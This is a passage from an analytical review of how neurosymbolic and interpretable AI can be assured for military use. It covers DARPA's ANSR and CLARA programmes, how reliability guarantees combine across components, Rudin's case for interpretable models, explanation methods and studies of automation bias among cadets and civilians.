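- It is robust to adversarial changes and to changes that are realistic for its field of use.
- An assurance framework supports it by combining different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
- Its behaviour is predictable with respect to a specification and to models of "fitness".

This is closer to an engineering standard than Bharadwaj's "interpretable, secure and fair", but it leaves out fairness. It also does not explicitly require that concepts mean what their names suggest. A system that swapped the concepts "medical marking" and "civilian vehicle" could still be robust and predictable in its "hold fire" decisions. Whether anyone noticed the swap would depend on the specification and the tests.

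DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists eight organisations that develop the algorithms: UCLA, the University of Central Florida, SRI International, Monash, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley and Collins Aerospace. Systems & Technology Research provides the test applications. SRI, Vanderbilt, Berkeley and Collins also work on assurance, the case for trusting the algorithms, so it matters that a separate organisation, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, evaluates the results. According to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, the institute has $5.4 million for its share of the work. It is developing a framework called TrinityNS, which combines logic programming with foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that DARPA was sceptical about in its 2022 call.

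The test mission is surveillance of a crowded city. A person chooses an area, and an autonomous vehicle explores it and builds a shared picture of friendly, hostile and neutral parties. The plan has three phases:

1. For 18 months, teams test parts of the mission in simulation. The tests of safe manoeuvring assume perfect perception, while those of scene understanding assume that a person guides the vehicle.
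2. For 15 months, they combine the parts and test the whole mission.
3. For another 15 months, they prepare and carry out live exercises at military sites.

The second phase is the more revealing test because perception errors then affect manoeuvres, which in turn affect what the sensors detect. The call used a start date of 5 January 2023 for budgets, so the programme would end in January 2027.

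The call aims for a tenfold improvement over current baselines. The projected baseline for object recognition was 60 per cent accuracy, so "tenfold" there can only mean cutting errors from 40 to 4 per cent. The call also requires evaluators to change the types and movements of people and vehicles in a scene, and performance should then drop by less than 5 per cent. Such changes could expose some shortcuts, for instance if a system that had mostly seen civilian ambulances were shown a military one. But the evaluators would have to score the concepts as well as the decisions, since a system that had swapped the concepts would still correctly hold fire on both.

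The call cites results that predate the programme. In one, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of objects' positions, with accuracy 30 to 40 per cent above the baseline in several cases. In another, a learned controller containing a small, verifiable program avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. These results made the programme reasonable to try. DARPA's programme page, *ANSR*, and SRI's page describe hypotheses but report no measured performance. The 4 and 5 per cent figures are therefore goals and do not yet show that joint training works in a city.

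### What the military survey establishes

In *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, Hagos and Rawat (2024) survey possible uses, including target recognition, decision support, logistics, maintenance, cybersecurity and training. They predict that neurosymbolic AI will drive "the AI-powered battlefield of the future". The survey contains no experiments of its own and no performance figures for these uses. Many of its examples concern AI in general. For instance, predicting when an engine will fail does not require a network trained together with logical rules.

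Its four "potential case studies" differ in how far they got:

- ANSR was at an early stage when the survey appeared, and Hagos and Rawat describe what its systems could do.
- A model for NATO generates and compares courses of action in a simulated battlespace. It combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, so it fits the term best.
- Deep Green, a DARPA concept from 2008, was to help commanders explore possible futures by updating a graph of them during an operation. The survey describes the idea but no neural network in it.
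- RAID, an earlier DARPA programme, predicted an enemy's tactical movements, and its developers evaluated it in wargames with human players. This is the nearest thing to a demonstration in the survey. RAID combined planning, game theory and machine learning, however, so it counts as neurosymbolic only in a loose sense.

Hagos and Rawat also give a general formula in which a function g combines a neuron's output with a symbolic rule. They do not specify g because it varies between designs. But g determines whether the rule is a penalty, which the network can still incur by violating the rule, or a calculation that is always applied, so the formula cannot support any claim about assurance.

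The survey is more useful on the obstacles. It notes that sensors work poorly in low light and that a classifier trained on the clothing of known combatants may mistake civilians who dress the same way for combatants. The technical challenges it covers include representing a battlefield in symbols and telling combatants from civilians. It does not cover reasoning shortcuts, through which a system can make correct decisions in every test while relying on the wrong concepts.

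## Composing many learned and logical components

ANSR and the designs described so far connect a few networks to one set of rules. A military system usually has many more parts, and different companies may have built them years apart. A detector finds objects, a tracker follows them, another program identifies them, a set of rules applies the commander's orders, and a planner suggests what to do. Each part may come with its own test record or proof, and a buyer would like to combine these into assurance for the whole system.

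Current practice makes that difficult. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) write that companies typically design and optimise such modules separately. This speeds up development but leaves the finished chain without any formal guarantee.

### How guarantees weaken in combination

Errors build up quickly along a chain. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Joseph Sifakis, 2026) gives the example of a language model that translates requests into database queries and gets 90 per cent of them right. If a task needs ten correct queries, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

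That figure assumes that the errors are independent. Without this assumption, the chance could be as low as 0, if exactly one query fails every time, or as high as 90 per cent, if all ten always fail together. The bound that holds in every case is a sum:

P(at least one part fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

If each of ten parts in a chain fails in at most 1 in 10,000 cases, the chain fails in at most 1 in 1,000, which is still a useful guarantee. Five conformal predictors, each with 95 per cent coverage, together guarantee only 75 per cent. Shared errors do no extra harm in a chain, but they make a backup less useful because it can fail at the same time as the part it backs up.

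The sum of the components' failure rates is valid only if each rate holds for the inputs that component receives from the others. Testing a planner with perfect tracks, as ANSR's first phase does for safe manoeuvring, shows little about how the planner performs when the tracker makes errors.

Components also lose information about uncertainty when they pass on only their conclusions. Suppose one program gives a 0.6 probability that a contact is hostile, and another gives a 0.6 probability that a hostile contact of this type is armed. If each reports only its most likely answer, the planner receives "hostile" and "armed" as facts, although the probability that both are true is 0.36.

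Counting the same evidence twice, by contrast, makes a system too confident. Suppose that a contact is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and that a hostile contact is four times as likely as a friendly one to produce a certain radar report. The report raises the probability of "hostile" to 80 per cent. If two programs each pass on an assessment based on that report, and a third treats the assessments as independent, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. That is enough to cross the firing threshold in the earlier example of a missile and an airliner, even though the system has received no new information.

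Components can also fail in combination because they use the same word differently. A shipping database might mark a vessel "civilian" if it is on a civil register, while the engagement rules use "civilian" to mean "protected from attack". A naval hospital ship is not on a civil register, yet the law protects it. Each component could be provably correct by its own definition, and the combined system could still treat the ship as unprotected.

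Finally, two parts may each rely on the other to behave well, which proofs can handle for some requirements. Suppose each of two vehicles will stay in its lane at the next step if the other has stayed in its own lane so far. If both start in their lanes, they will always stay there, because their good behaviour up to each step guarantees it at the next. But this reasoning fails when the requirement is that something should eventually happen. If each vehicle waits at a narrow bridge until the other has crossed, neither moves, even though both obey their rules. Sifakis warns that large groups of agents can develop such deadlocks even if every agent is safe alone. He cites a fleet of self-driving vehicles that blocked an intersection for hours because each followed its own optimisation program.

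### The CLARA programme

DARPA's CLARA, which opened in February 2026, is the fullest current proposal for assuring such combinations. Its manager, Grosof, defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. An answer is verifiable if a computer can check it by automatically producing a proof. It is explainable if people, ideally subject experts who know little logic, can follow the proof and edit the knowledge behind it, so the programme also limits the length of explanations. The logic is supposed to give all parts a shared meaning for their terms, which would address the problem with "civilian".

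Grosof wants to base machine learning itself on logic, so that a proof could continue through a learned component instead of stopping at its output. He gives DeepProbLog as one example of how this might work. If two assessments rely on the same radar report, such a system can trace both back to it and avoid counting it twice.

The main targets for teams that develop these methods are as follows:

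| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | All outputs verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the state of the art | Same |
| Reliability of the combined system | Better than a conventionally built system | Same |
| Kinds of component in one tight combination | At least two: one learned, one reasoning | At least three: two learned, one reasoning |
| Computing time | Polynomial for inference (producing answers) | Polynomial for inference and training |
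| Training data needed | No target | Less than the state of the art |

A verifiable answer can still be wrong if the learned inputs are wrong. If the best existing classifier mislabels four contacts in 100, a CLARA team can meet the first target with a system that also mislabels four in 100 but supplies a valid proof each time. When a bidder asked about grounding, DARPA (2026) said only that the teams' techniques "could" address it.

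The reliability measure can also give a high score to a system that makes rare but serious errors. Grosof expects evaluators to use the area under the ROC curve or something similar. This is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a hostile contact, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A system would score 0.999 out of 1 if it ranked every contact perfectly except for one in 1,000 friendly aircraft, which it rated as more hostile than any real enemy. The target does mention edge cases, so whether the evaluation reveals such errors depends largely on how many of these cases the evaluators include.

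Each team also proposes its own task and the existing systems for comparison, but independent evaluators check the results. The evaluators set common problems at two hackathons to test whether the methods work together, and a separate group of developers builds a software library with shared data formats.

According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, the first phase lasts 15 months and an optional second phase lasts nine months. Each award is worth up to $2 million, including computing costs, which is enough to develop a method but far too little to train a leading language model. DARPA planned to make awards by 16 June 2026 but does not appear to have published a list of the winners. If work began on 22 June as planned, the first phase will end in September 2027, and results for most of the targets are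 unlikely much before then.

### Expressive rules and computing time

The more a rule language can express, the longer a computer may need to draw conclusions. A program has to check a rule about pairs of contacts against every pair, and a rule about five contacts against every group of five. With 200 contacts, a simple program would try 200⁵, or 320 billion, combinations. At a billion a second, this takes more than five minutes, and with 400 contacts it takes almost three hours. The time is still polynomial, because the exponent stays at 5 however many contacts there are. A CLARA team could therefore meet the target for computing time with a system that is too slow for tactical decisions.

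Probabilities make the problem much worse. Grosof gives the example of 600 yes-or-no statements. A full description of how likely they are to be true together, called a joint distribution, needs one number for every combination of answers, or about

2⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ numbers.

No computer could store them. But if the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, each group needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 numbers, and the total is

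60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440.

To find the probability of any complete set of answers, the computer multiplies 60 of these numbers, one from each group.

The result can be badly wrong if the groups are connected, because the model treats them as independent. Suppose that each of 60 groups describes one sensor and includes the statement "this sensor is jammed", which has a probability of 1 per cent. In the model, the chance of losing all 60 sensors at once is 0.01⁶⁰, or 10⁻¹²⁰. If a single enemy jammer affects every sensor, the true chance is 1 per cent. A proof that the system will almost never lose all its sensors would then be correct for the model but not for the real system.

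The engineer can repair this model by adding the statement "a jammer is active" and giving each group two sets of numbers, one for each case. The groups are then conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once the state of the jammer is known. This roughly doubles the total to 123,000. With 20 common causes that each affect every group, the total would rise to about 64 billion. If each group depended on only three of the 20, about half a million would be enough. The method works best when most causes affect only a few groups and the engineer has identified all of them. Even a small model may still be slow to give answers, because calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general.

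A bidder asked DARPA what happens when nobody knows the structure in advance or when it changes with the data. DARPA replied that learning the structure is one of the programme's challenges and need not bring back the impossible computing times. That is true for some structures; for example, computers can quickly find the best model whose connections form a tree. But peacetime training data will not reveal a connection that exists only when an enemy switches on a jammer.

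Engineers can also calculate bounds without assuming independence. If two statements each have a probability of at least 0.9, the probability that both are true is at least 0.8, however they are related. DARPA wants CLARA systems to attach this kind of information to their probabilities, so that the next component in a chain can account for how reliable they are. But the bounds weaken with each added statement, and for ten statements at 0.9 the guaranteed minimum is zero.

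### Stopping early with "undefined"

Some rules would keep a computer running for ever. For instance, the rule "if a boat can be at a place after n minutes, it can be at any neighbouring place after n + 1" always produces another conclusion. Grosof prevents this with a technique called restraint, which adds a third truth value, "undefined", to true and false. The designer sets a limit in advance, such as 20 minutes of movement, and the system marks anything beyond it as undefined instead of working it out.

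Suppose that, under a second rule, the system ignores a boat if no route brings it within range of a convoy, and that the search reaches its limit without finding a route. A program that treats every unproved statement as false would conclude that no route exists and ignore the boat, much as Patriot's rules treated a missing reply as evidence against the Tornado. With the third value, "a route exists" is undefined, so "no route exists" is undefined too, and the system does not conclude that it can ignore the boat.

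A statement can be true or false even if part of it is undefined. "A or B" is true if A is true, even if B is undefined, and "A and B" is false if A is false. The system can therefore reach many conclusions, and those remain correct. It is incomplete, however, because some true statements will stay undefined.

Grosof explains "undefined" as "don't-care", which fits a bank that has decided to ignore tiny transactions better than a convoy that needs to know about the boat. Someone has to decide what the system does when the answer is "undefined". There is a further risk if the next program accepts only yes or no, because the connection between the two programs has to turn "undefined" into one or the other. A system could also avoid all errors by answering "undefined" to everything, so CLARA's error target means little unless evaluators count unanswered questions.

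### Built in or added on

Most companies that want a language model to reason reliably connect it to a separate solver or proof checker. DARPA calls this "tack-on" approach "an importantly limited way of providing assurance". The agency told bidders that in a tack-on design the learned model sends requests to an external reasoning system, whereas in a built-in design the model's training and answers both depend on automated reasoning. CLARA teams may use language models if they build reasoning into the models.

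The added-on design has the better record so far because of the machine-checked proofs described earlier, in which a sound checker makes up for an unreliable model. Logic-LM divides the work the same way for reasoning problems in ordinary language. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes it as a language model that proposes a chain of reasoning and a symbolic solver that checks whether the chain is valid.

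DARPA is also funding added-on reasoning in another programme, Intrinsic Market Resilience, which looks for weaknesses in the rules of financial markets. The Vanguard USA's *DARPA IMR program targets weaknesses in market designs* describes the preliminary study, in which researchers used regulatory filings to write a model of about 10 per cent of Nasdaq's order processing by hand. They conjectured that the order book contains only orders that can be executed, but a reasoning engine found counterexamples. A language model then added assumptions so that the analysis would not stop at trivial flaws. The team repaired the model by banning an unusual use of one type of order, and proved the conjecture for the repaired version. By the programme's third phase, DARPA wants 95 per cent of such conjectures to end in a proof or a counterexample.

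This is an impressive use of the method, but the proof covers a tenth of the order processing, as the researchers understood it from the filings. Any assumption that excludes a trivial flaw might also exclude a serious one. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a language called Lara that at least makes such assumptions visible. Scientists send the strict logical steps of a claim to external provers. For weaker steps, they must answer set questions, such as whether a trial was randomised. A claim that passes holds only relative to the stated policy, provers and evidence. To carry a claim over to another paper, scientists must declare how the two papers' terms correspond, and a program checks whether the claim keeps its status after the translation. The shipping database and the engagement rules would need a similar translation between their uses of "civilian".

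Chiatti and colleagues point out that when a language model uses external tools, reliability depends on which tool it selects and how it combines the results, and that both steps are often brittle. For example, a planner with a perfect route checker could skip the check, submit an outdated route or misinterpret the result. In a long task, an early mistake can spread to later steps.

Designers can prevent the first of these failures by making the check compulsory. If every command must pass through a verified gate, like the X-62A's safety trips, the check runs whether or not the model requests it. Grosof's preference for guardrails inside models therefore seems wrong for limits that a gate can check from the command and independent data, such as airspeed or an officer's approval.

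A gate is much less useful when the error is a false conclusion several steps earlier, because the final command may still look acceptable. It can also reject so many proposals that the system gets nothing done. Built-in reasoning could help with both problems, because people could inspect the intermediate conclusions and the system could avoid producing forbidden answers. Language models already avoid forbidden answers on a small scale. Chiatti and colleagues mention methods that give zero probability to any output that would break a required grammar.

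However, nobody has shown that built-in reasoning works for large systems, and its rules can still be applied to concepts the system has learned wrongly. DARPA researchers see "preliminary hope" in existing examples but also significant limitations in their range and speed, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists fully verified neurosymbolic systems among future milestones.

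Some successful systems fall between the two designs. Chiatti and colleagues classify AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, as a tight integration because its network works directly on formal proofs and can learn from the results. But the network cannot explain why it proposes a particular step, and the guarantee comes from the proof checker Lean. A designer can likewise build rules into a planner and put a gate after it. If the budget covers only one, the gate is the safer choice today, because engineers already know how to verify it.

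### Sifakis's case for joining the two kinds of AI

Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on model checking, also wants to combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, but he starts from the needs of systems engineers. He writes that safety-critical tasks require failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which nobody can currently achieve with AI components. He also argues that expecting reasoning to emerge from ever larger models is a gamble without technical foundation. AI models now prove hard theorems, which counts against this second argument. But his point about reliability stands, because a model can reason very well and still fail far more often than once in 100 million hours.

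Sifakis doubts that testing can close the gap, partly because learned drivers behave inconsistently. He reports that in simulations of four open autopilots, a vehicle could succeed in a difficult scene yet fail in a simpler version with fewer obstacles. These results contradict the assumption of testers, who often concentrate on the hardest situations and expect a system that copes with them to cope with easier ones.

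His proposed agent has an explicit memory that contains its goals, the rules it must obey and the values it uses to choose between permitted actions. The programs for perception, for reacting to events and for monitoring the agent's own condition all read this memory and update it. Engineers could then check properties that they cannot judge from behaviour alone. For example, agent x is dishonest about a statement p if

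says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p),

meaning that x asserts p while its memory contains the opposite.

Suppose a decision aid marks a road as clear and the road turns out to be mined. The aid may have had no report of mines, or it may have had one and failed to use it. The first failure calls for better data and the second for a different planner, but they look the same from outside. Investigators could tell them apart if the aid had an explicit memory.

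This works only if the memory determines what the agent does. A learned planner could have access to a rule and still act on patterns from its training. Sifakis presents a theoretical design without experiments, and calls the use of explicit knowledge a potential way to make up for weak safety guarantees, "not a proven solution". He also considers large systems of interacting agents too complex to validate formally. This does not contradict CLARA's main target, a proof for each answer, because dozens of agents could each prove every answer they give and still block one another at the bridge.

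### Shared knowledge on separate machines

The parts of a system can keep definitions and facts consistent more easily when they can all consult the same memory. Vehicles with weak radio links cannot do this, and a university project called SOLIR will study what they should share instead. Ventsias (2026), writing for the University of Maryland in October, reports that the Department of Defense is funding the project with $7.5 million over five years. Salim El Rouayheb of Rutgers leads it, with researchers from Maryland, the University of Illinois Chicago, MIT and Drexel. The grant is part of a competitive round for basic research in which 20 teams won funding from 451 initial proposals, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*.

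The researchers plan to combine rule-based reasoning with information theory, the mathematics of how much data a message needs. They want to learn how to update and compress an ontology, a structured description of concepts and their relationships, without losing information needed for later reasoning. They will release open-source software and test it on applications such as autonomous systems and emergency response.

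How far a system can compress its knowledge depends on the rules that will use that knowledge. In the earlier checkpoint example, one vehicle could send the others a single bit for each contact, "protected" or "not protected", and they could all correctly apply the rule to hold fire. If the commander then ordered them to search civilian vehicles but let medical ones pass, they could not carry out the order, because the bit does not distinguish the two. A second bit would distinguish them, but the designer would have had to foresee the need for it.

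## Interpretable models and explanations that people can check

Most image classifiers and learned pilots are black boxes, which means nobody can follow how they get from an input to an answer. A common remedy is to add a second, simpler model that explains the answers. *TADM 2021*, the call for papers for the Naval Research Laboratory group's first workshop, raises the question of whether such "adjunct models" make the whole process trustworthy enough. It notes that critics would use only interpretable models, which people can understand directly, for decisions that affect human safety, but it raises doubts about whether such models are accurate or practical enough. One of these critics, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, was an invited speaker.

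### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanatory model cannot match a black box everywhere, because a model that did could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90 per cent of cases is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

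A simple model built to explain a complex one may give the same answer for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. In a military example, a network might classify contacts by speed in a region where most fast contacts come from the north. A simple model could then wrongly explain one classification as "hostile because it came from the north". An officer who knew that this contact had taken off from a friendly northern airfield might overrule the network for a bad reason.

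Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a neural network's answer. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially alike, so they do not show why the network prefers one label.

Black-box models are also hard to combine with outside information. A judge who does not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime cannot tell how far to adjust its score. An officer who hears something new over the radio has the same problem with an opaque threat score.

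Finally, Rudin argues that black boxes are rarely more accurate than interpretable models. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In her work on New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different learning methods varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Understandable results helped the team correct the data and improved accuracy much more. Her theoretical argument is that limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough set of such models probably includes a simple one. She proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

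The argument depends most on this premise about accuracy. If a black box made far fewer fatal mistakes than any readable model, a commander could reasonably prefer it, just as doctors prescribe effective drugs that nobody fully understands.

### Accuracy on images and signals

Rudin makes her claim mainly for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. Radar tracks have such features, including speed, height and heading, but a single pixel or radio sample has no meaning on its own.

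For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, called prototypes. One such network identifies a sparrow by how similar its head, throat and feathers are to stored examples. These similarities determine the answer, so the explanation is part of the calculation. She reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from.

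This answers the objection only in part. The network learns its own measure of similarity, so a user can see that it matched two ships' bows but not whether it did so by their shape or by the haze around them. Rudin also bases interpretability for images on the way experts point to parts of a picture. Designers have no such example to follow for a radio signal if no expert can point to parts of it.

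A navy can keep a rule list secret from the enemy, who might exploit it, and still let its own crews read it. Companies sometimes defend secrecy for the same reason, saying that people would exploit a published model. Rudin replies that a good score should be hard to exploit, because someone who improves a credit score should really become more creditworthy. That reply does not apply to a hostile pilot, who can transmit a civil code without becoming a civilian.

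Rudin's case for interpretable models is therefore strong for decisions based on tracks and reported facts, but unproven for recognition from raw sensor data. Designers can use black-box models only for recognition and make the later steps readable.

### Learning a short list of rules

A program can learn readable rules directly from data. CORELS, the method behind the three rules for Florida, looks for the list that minimises

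share of training errors + λ × number of rules,

where the designer chooses λ, the price of an extra rule. Suppose that λ is 0.01 and that these are the best lists of each length for classifying vessels:

| Rules | Training errors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.060 + 0.020 = 0.080 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.045 + 0.030 = 0.075 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.040 + 0.040 = 0.080 |

The program chooses the list of three rules. It can also skip every list with eight or more rules, because the penalty for the rules alone would be at least 0.08. With mathematical shortcuts like this, CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods, which add one condition at a time, may use 200 conditions where five would be enough.

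The formula treats all errors alike, so it neglects rare cases such as the airliners with broken transponders in the earlier example, which made up one contact in 10,000. A rule that protects them can reduce the error by at most 0.0001, far less than the 0.01 penalty for including it, so the program will leave it out. Anyone who reads the list can see that the rule is missing, and an engineer can add it by hand or give such errors more weight.

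### Extracting a tree and verifying it

A learned pilot has a policy, which assigns an action to each situation. An engineer can convert such a policy into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. In VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, this works roughly as follows:

1. Run the trained network in a simulator and record its action in each situation.
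2. Fit a small tree to these records.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in every situation the tree gets into.
4. Add the new records, fit another tree, and repeat. Situations in which a wrong action costs more get more weight.

The third step matters because a tree's small mistakes can lead to situations that the network itself never encountered.

Suppose the result is a tree that keeps a vehicle near a centre line. It steers left if the vehicle is more than 0.5 metres to the right, steers right if it is more than 0.5 metres to the left, and otherwise goes straight. Each correction moves the vehicle 0.4 metres, and wind can add up to 0.1 metres either way. If the vehicle starts within 1 metre of the line, a proof needs only three cases:

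- More than 0.5 metres to the right: the new position is between 0 and 0.7 metres to the right.
- More than 0.5 metres to the left: the same range applies on the left.
- Otherwise: the vehicle ends up at most 0.6 metres from the line.

It therefore always stays within 1 metre. Bastani and colleagues proved in a similar way that a decision tree never loses at a toy version of the video game Pong. The method works best when the inputs are a few physical quantities, since a small tree that tests single pixels is unlikely to recognise a ship.

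The proof applies only to the tree. If designers leave the network in control and use the tree only to explain it, the proof guarantees nothing where the two disagree, even if that happens in just 1 per cent of situations. An adjunct model like this makes the process more trustworthy only if it replaces the black-box model.

### The facts that fix an answer

Logic-based explanations avoid the mismatch between two models. Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues proposed them for learned models in 2019. Let v be the input and N(v) the answer. A set S of input facts explains the answer if

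N(x) = N(v) for every x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S.

In other words, nothing outside S can change the answer. A useful explanation is also as small as possible.

Take a rule with three features, under which a contact counts as civilian if it has a civil code and is either in an air corridor or not on an attack run:

civilian ↔ code ∧ (corridor ∨ ¬attack run).

A contact has a civil code, is in the corridor and is not on an attack run, so the answer is "civilian". To explain it, the computer starts with all three facts and tries to remove each one:

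1. Let "attack run" be true or false. The answer remains "civilian" either way, so this fact is unnecessary.
2. Let "corridor" vary as well. The contact could now be outside the corridor and on an attack run, which would change the answer, so this fact has to stay.
3. Let "code" vary instead. Without a code, the contact is not civilian, so this fact has to stay too.

The explanation is {code, corridor}. If the computer had tried to remove "corridor" first, it would have found {code, no attack run}, which is equally valid. No single fact is enough, so both sets are as small as possible. With more features, this procedure still finds a set from which nothing can be removed, but finding the smallest possible set can take much longer.

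The crew can also infer from the explanation {code, corridor} that the system would still call this contact civilian if it began an attack run. An officer who sees the aircraft dive therefore knows that the system's answer does not take the dive into account. Judges lack this information about COMPAS. Rudin's claim that explanations must be unfaithful applies to models that imitate the whole black box, whereas a logic-based explanation describes one answer and is proved correct.

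For a neural network, however, each removal requires a proof that covers every possible value of the freed inputs. This is the search for counterexamples described earlier, usually over a much larger region than a small pixel radius. An explanation of an image may also consist of thousands of pixels, which would mean little to a crew. Even an exact explanation may rest on misleading facts. "Missile-like path, no reply" would have explained exactly why Patriot classified the Tornado as a missile, but the missing reply was misleading.

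### Proofs as explanations

When a system reaches its conclusions by applying rules, the proof records the reasoning itself, so it cannot differ from that reasoning as an adjunct model can. A reader who disagrees with a conclusion can look through the proof for a false fact or bad rule and correct it. Grosof's example of such a reader is a bank's compliance officer.

A complete proof may still be too long to read. CLARA therefore requires proofs to be arranged in layers and written in a style close to ordinary argument. Each step unfolds into at most ten parts, so three layers can hold 1,000 elementary steps (10 × 10 × 10). A reader who doubts one conclusion opens one line in each layer and reads at most 30 lines. The limit of ten parts is slightly above the five to nine items that people can handle at once, according to research Rudin cites.

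The number of parts in an explanation does not measure how hard each part is to judge. For example, "The classifier gives a hostile score of 0.93" is a single line, but a reader cannot check it unless the explanation also shows how the classifier reached that score.

CLARA's developers can also meet the ten-part limit without showing that their explanations improve anyone's decisions. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a bidder asks whether logical proofs are enough to establish "strong explainability to humans" or whether teams should plan for the ethical review that experiments on people require. DARPA replies that it does not expect developers to need such a review. This does not prevent the independent evaluators from running experiments.

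### How people use advice from a machine

One relevant error is automation bias, which means relying too much on an aid, for instance by following wrong advice or failing to act because no alarm sounded. Another is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice.

The most direct military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

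Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials with an AI adviser, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These shares include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the shares were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences.

Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot establish this, partly because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. In practice rounds, the civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 77 per cent for the cadets. The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in real life, but in the experiment the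 description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overestimates aversion, because it seems to include people who agreed with the advice from the start and had no reason to switch. The 702 civilians each did five easy trials, about 45 per cent of them with an AI adviser. That makes roughly 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 counted in the study.

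A little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) gave 9,000 adults the same aircraft task. The share who changed their answers after AI advice rose with knowledge and experience of AI up to a middling level, then fell. A short introductory course could therefore make novices trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

People relied on advice far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot that had warned them it could be wrong gave advice that was in fact random.

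| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants' confidence rose by about 16 per cent in both experiments, although its agreement was random and therefore no evidence that they were right. The participants were civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues did not model the task on real military procedures. But the experiments show how much people may defer to advice when they can check it only against a vague memory. The cadets, by contrast, could compare the aircraft's visible features with a guide.

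Expertise also seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Several experiments use a simulated control station where people choose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an aid recommended the right vehicle 75 per cent of the time. Participants made better use of the aid when the display showed how it had calculated its recommendation, but showing its confidence made no difference. A confidence score, unlike a fuel calculation, gives a person nothing to check.

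*Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested 73 students on the same kind of task. It reports that such displays had a benefit of 0.43 standard deviations in the team's earlier studies. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average performer above about two-thirds of the people who see less information. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews earlier research, including studies in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when they could see more of the reasoning.

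But information can also increase trust without improving decisions. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people given more information reported higher trust and worked faster, but their decisions improved only if they also received a recommendation. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong. However, in *Engaging with AI* (2025), written explanations had no statistically significant effect on how accurate people thought the system was.

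The results are consistent with each other if an explanation's value depends on whether it helps people find errors. The vehicle displays gave people numbers to compare, while a fluent justification for a wrong answer may only make the answer sound better. Even a faithful explanation of a recommendation is therefore not enough to make a process trustworthy.

### When the operator has only seconds

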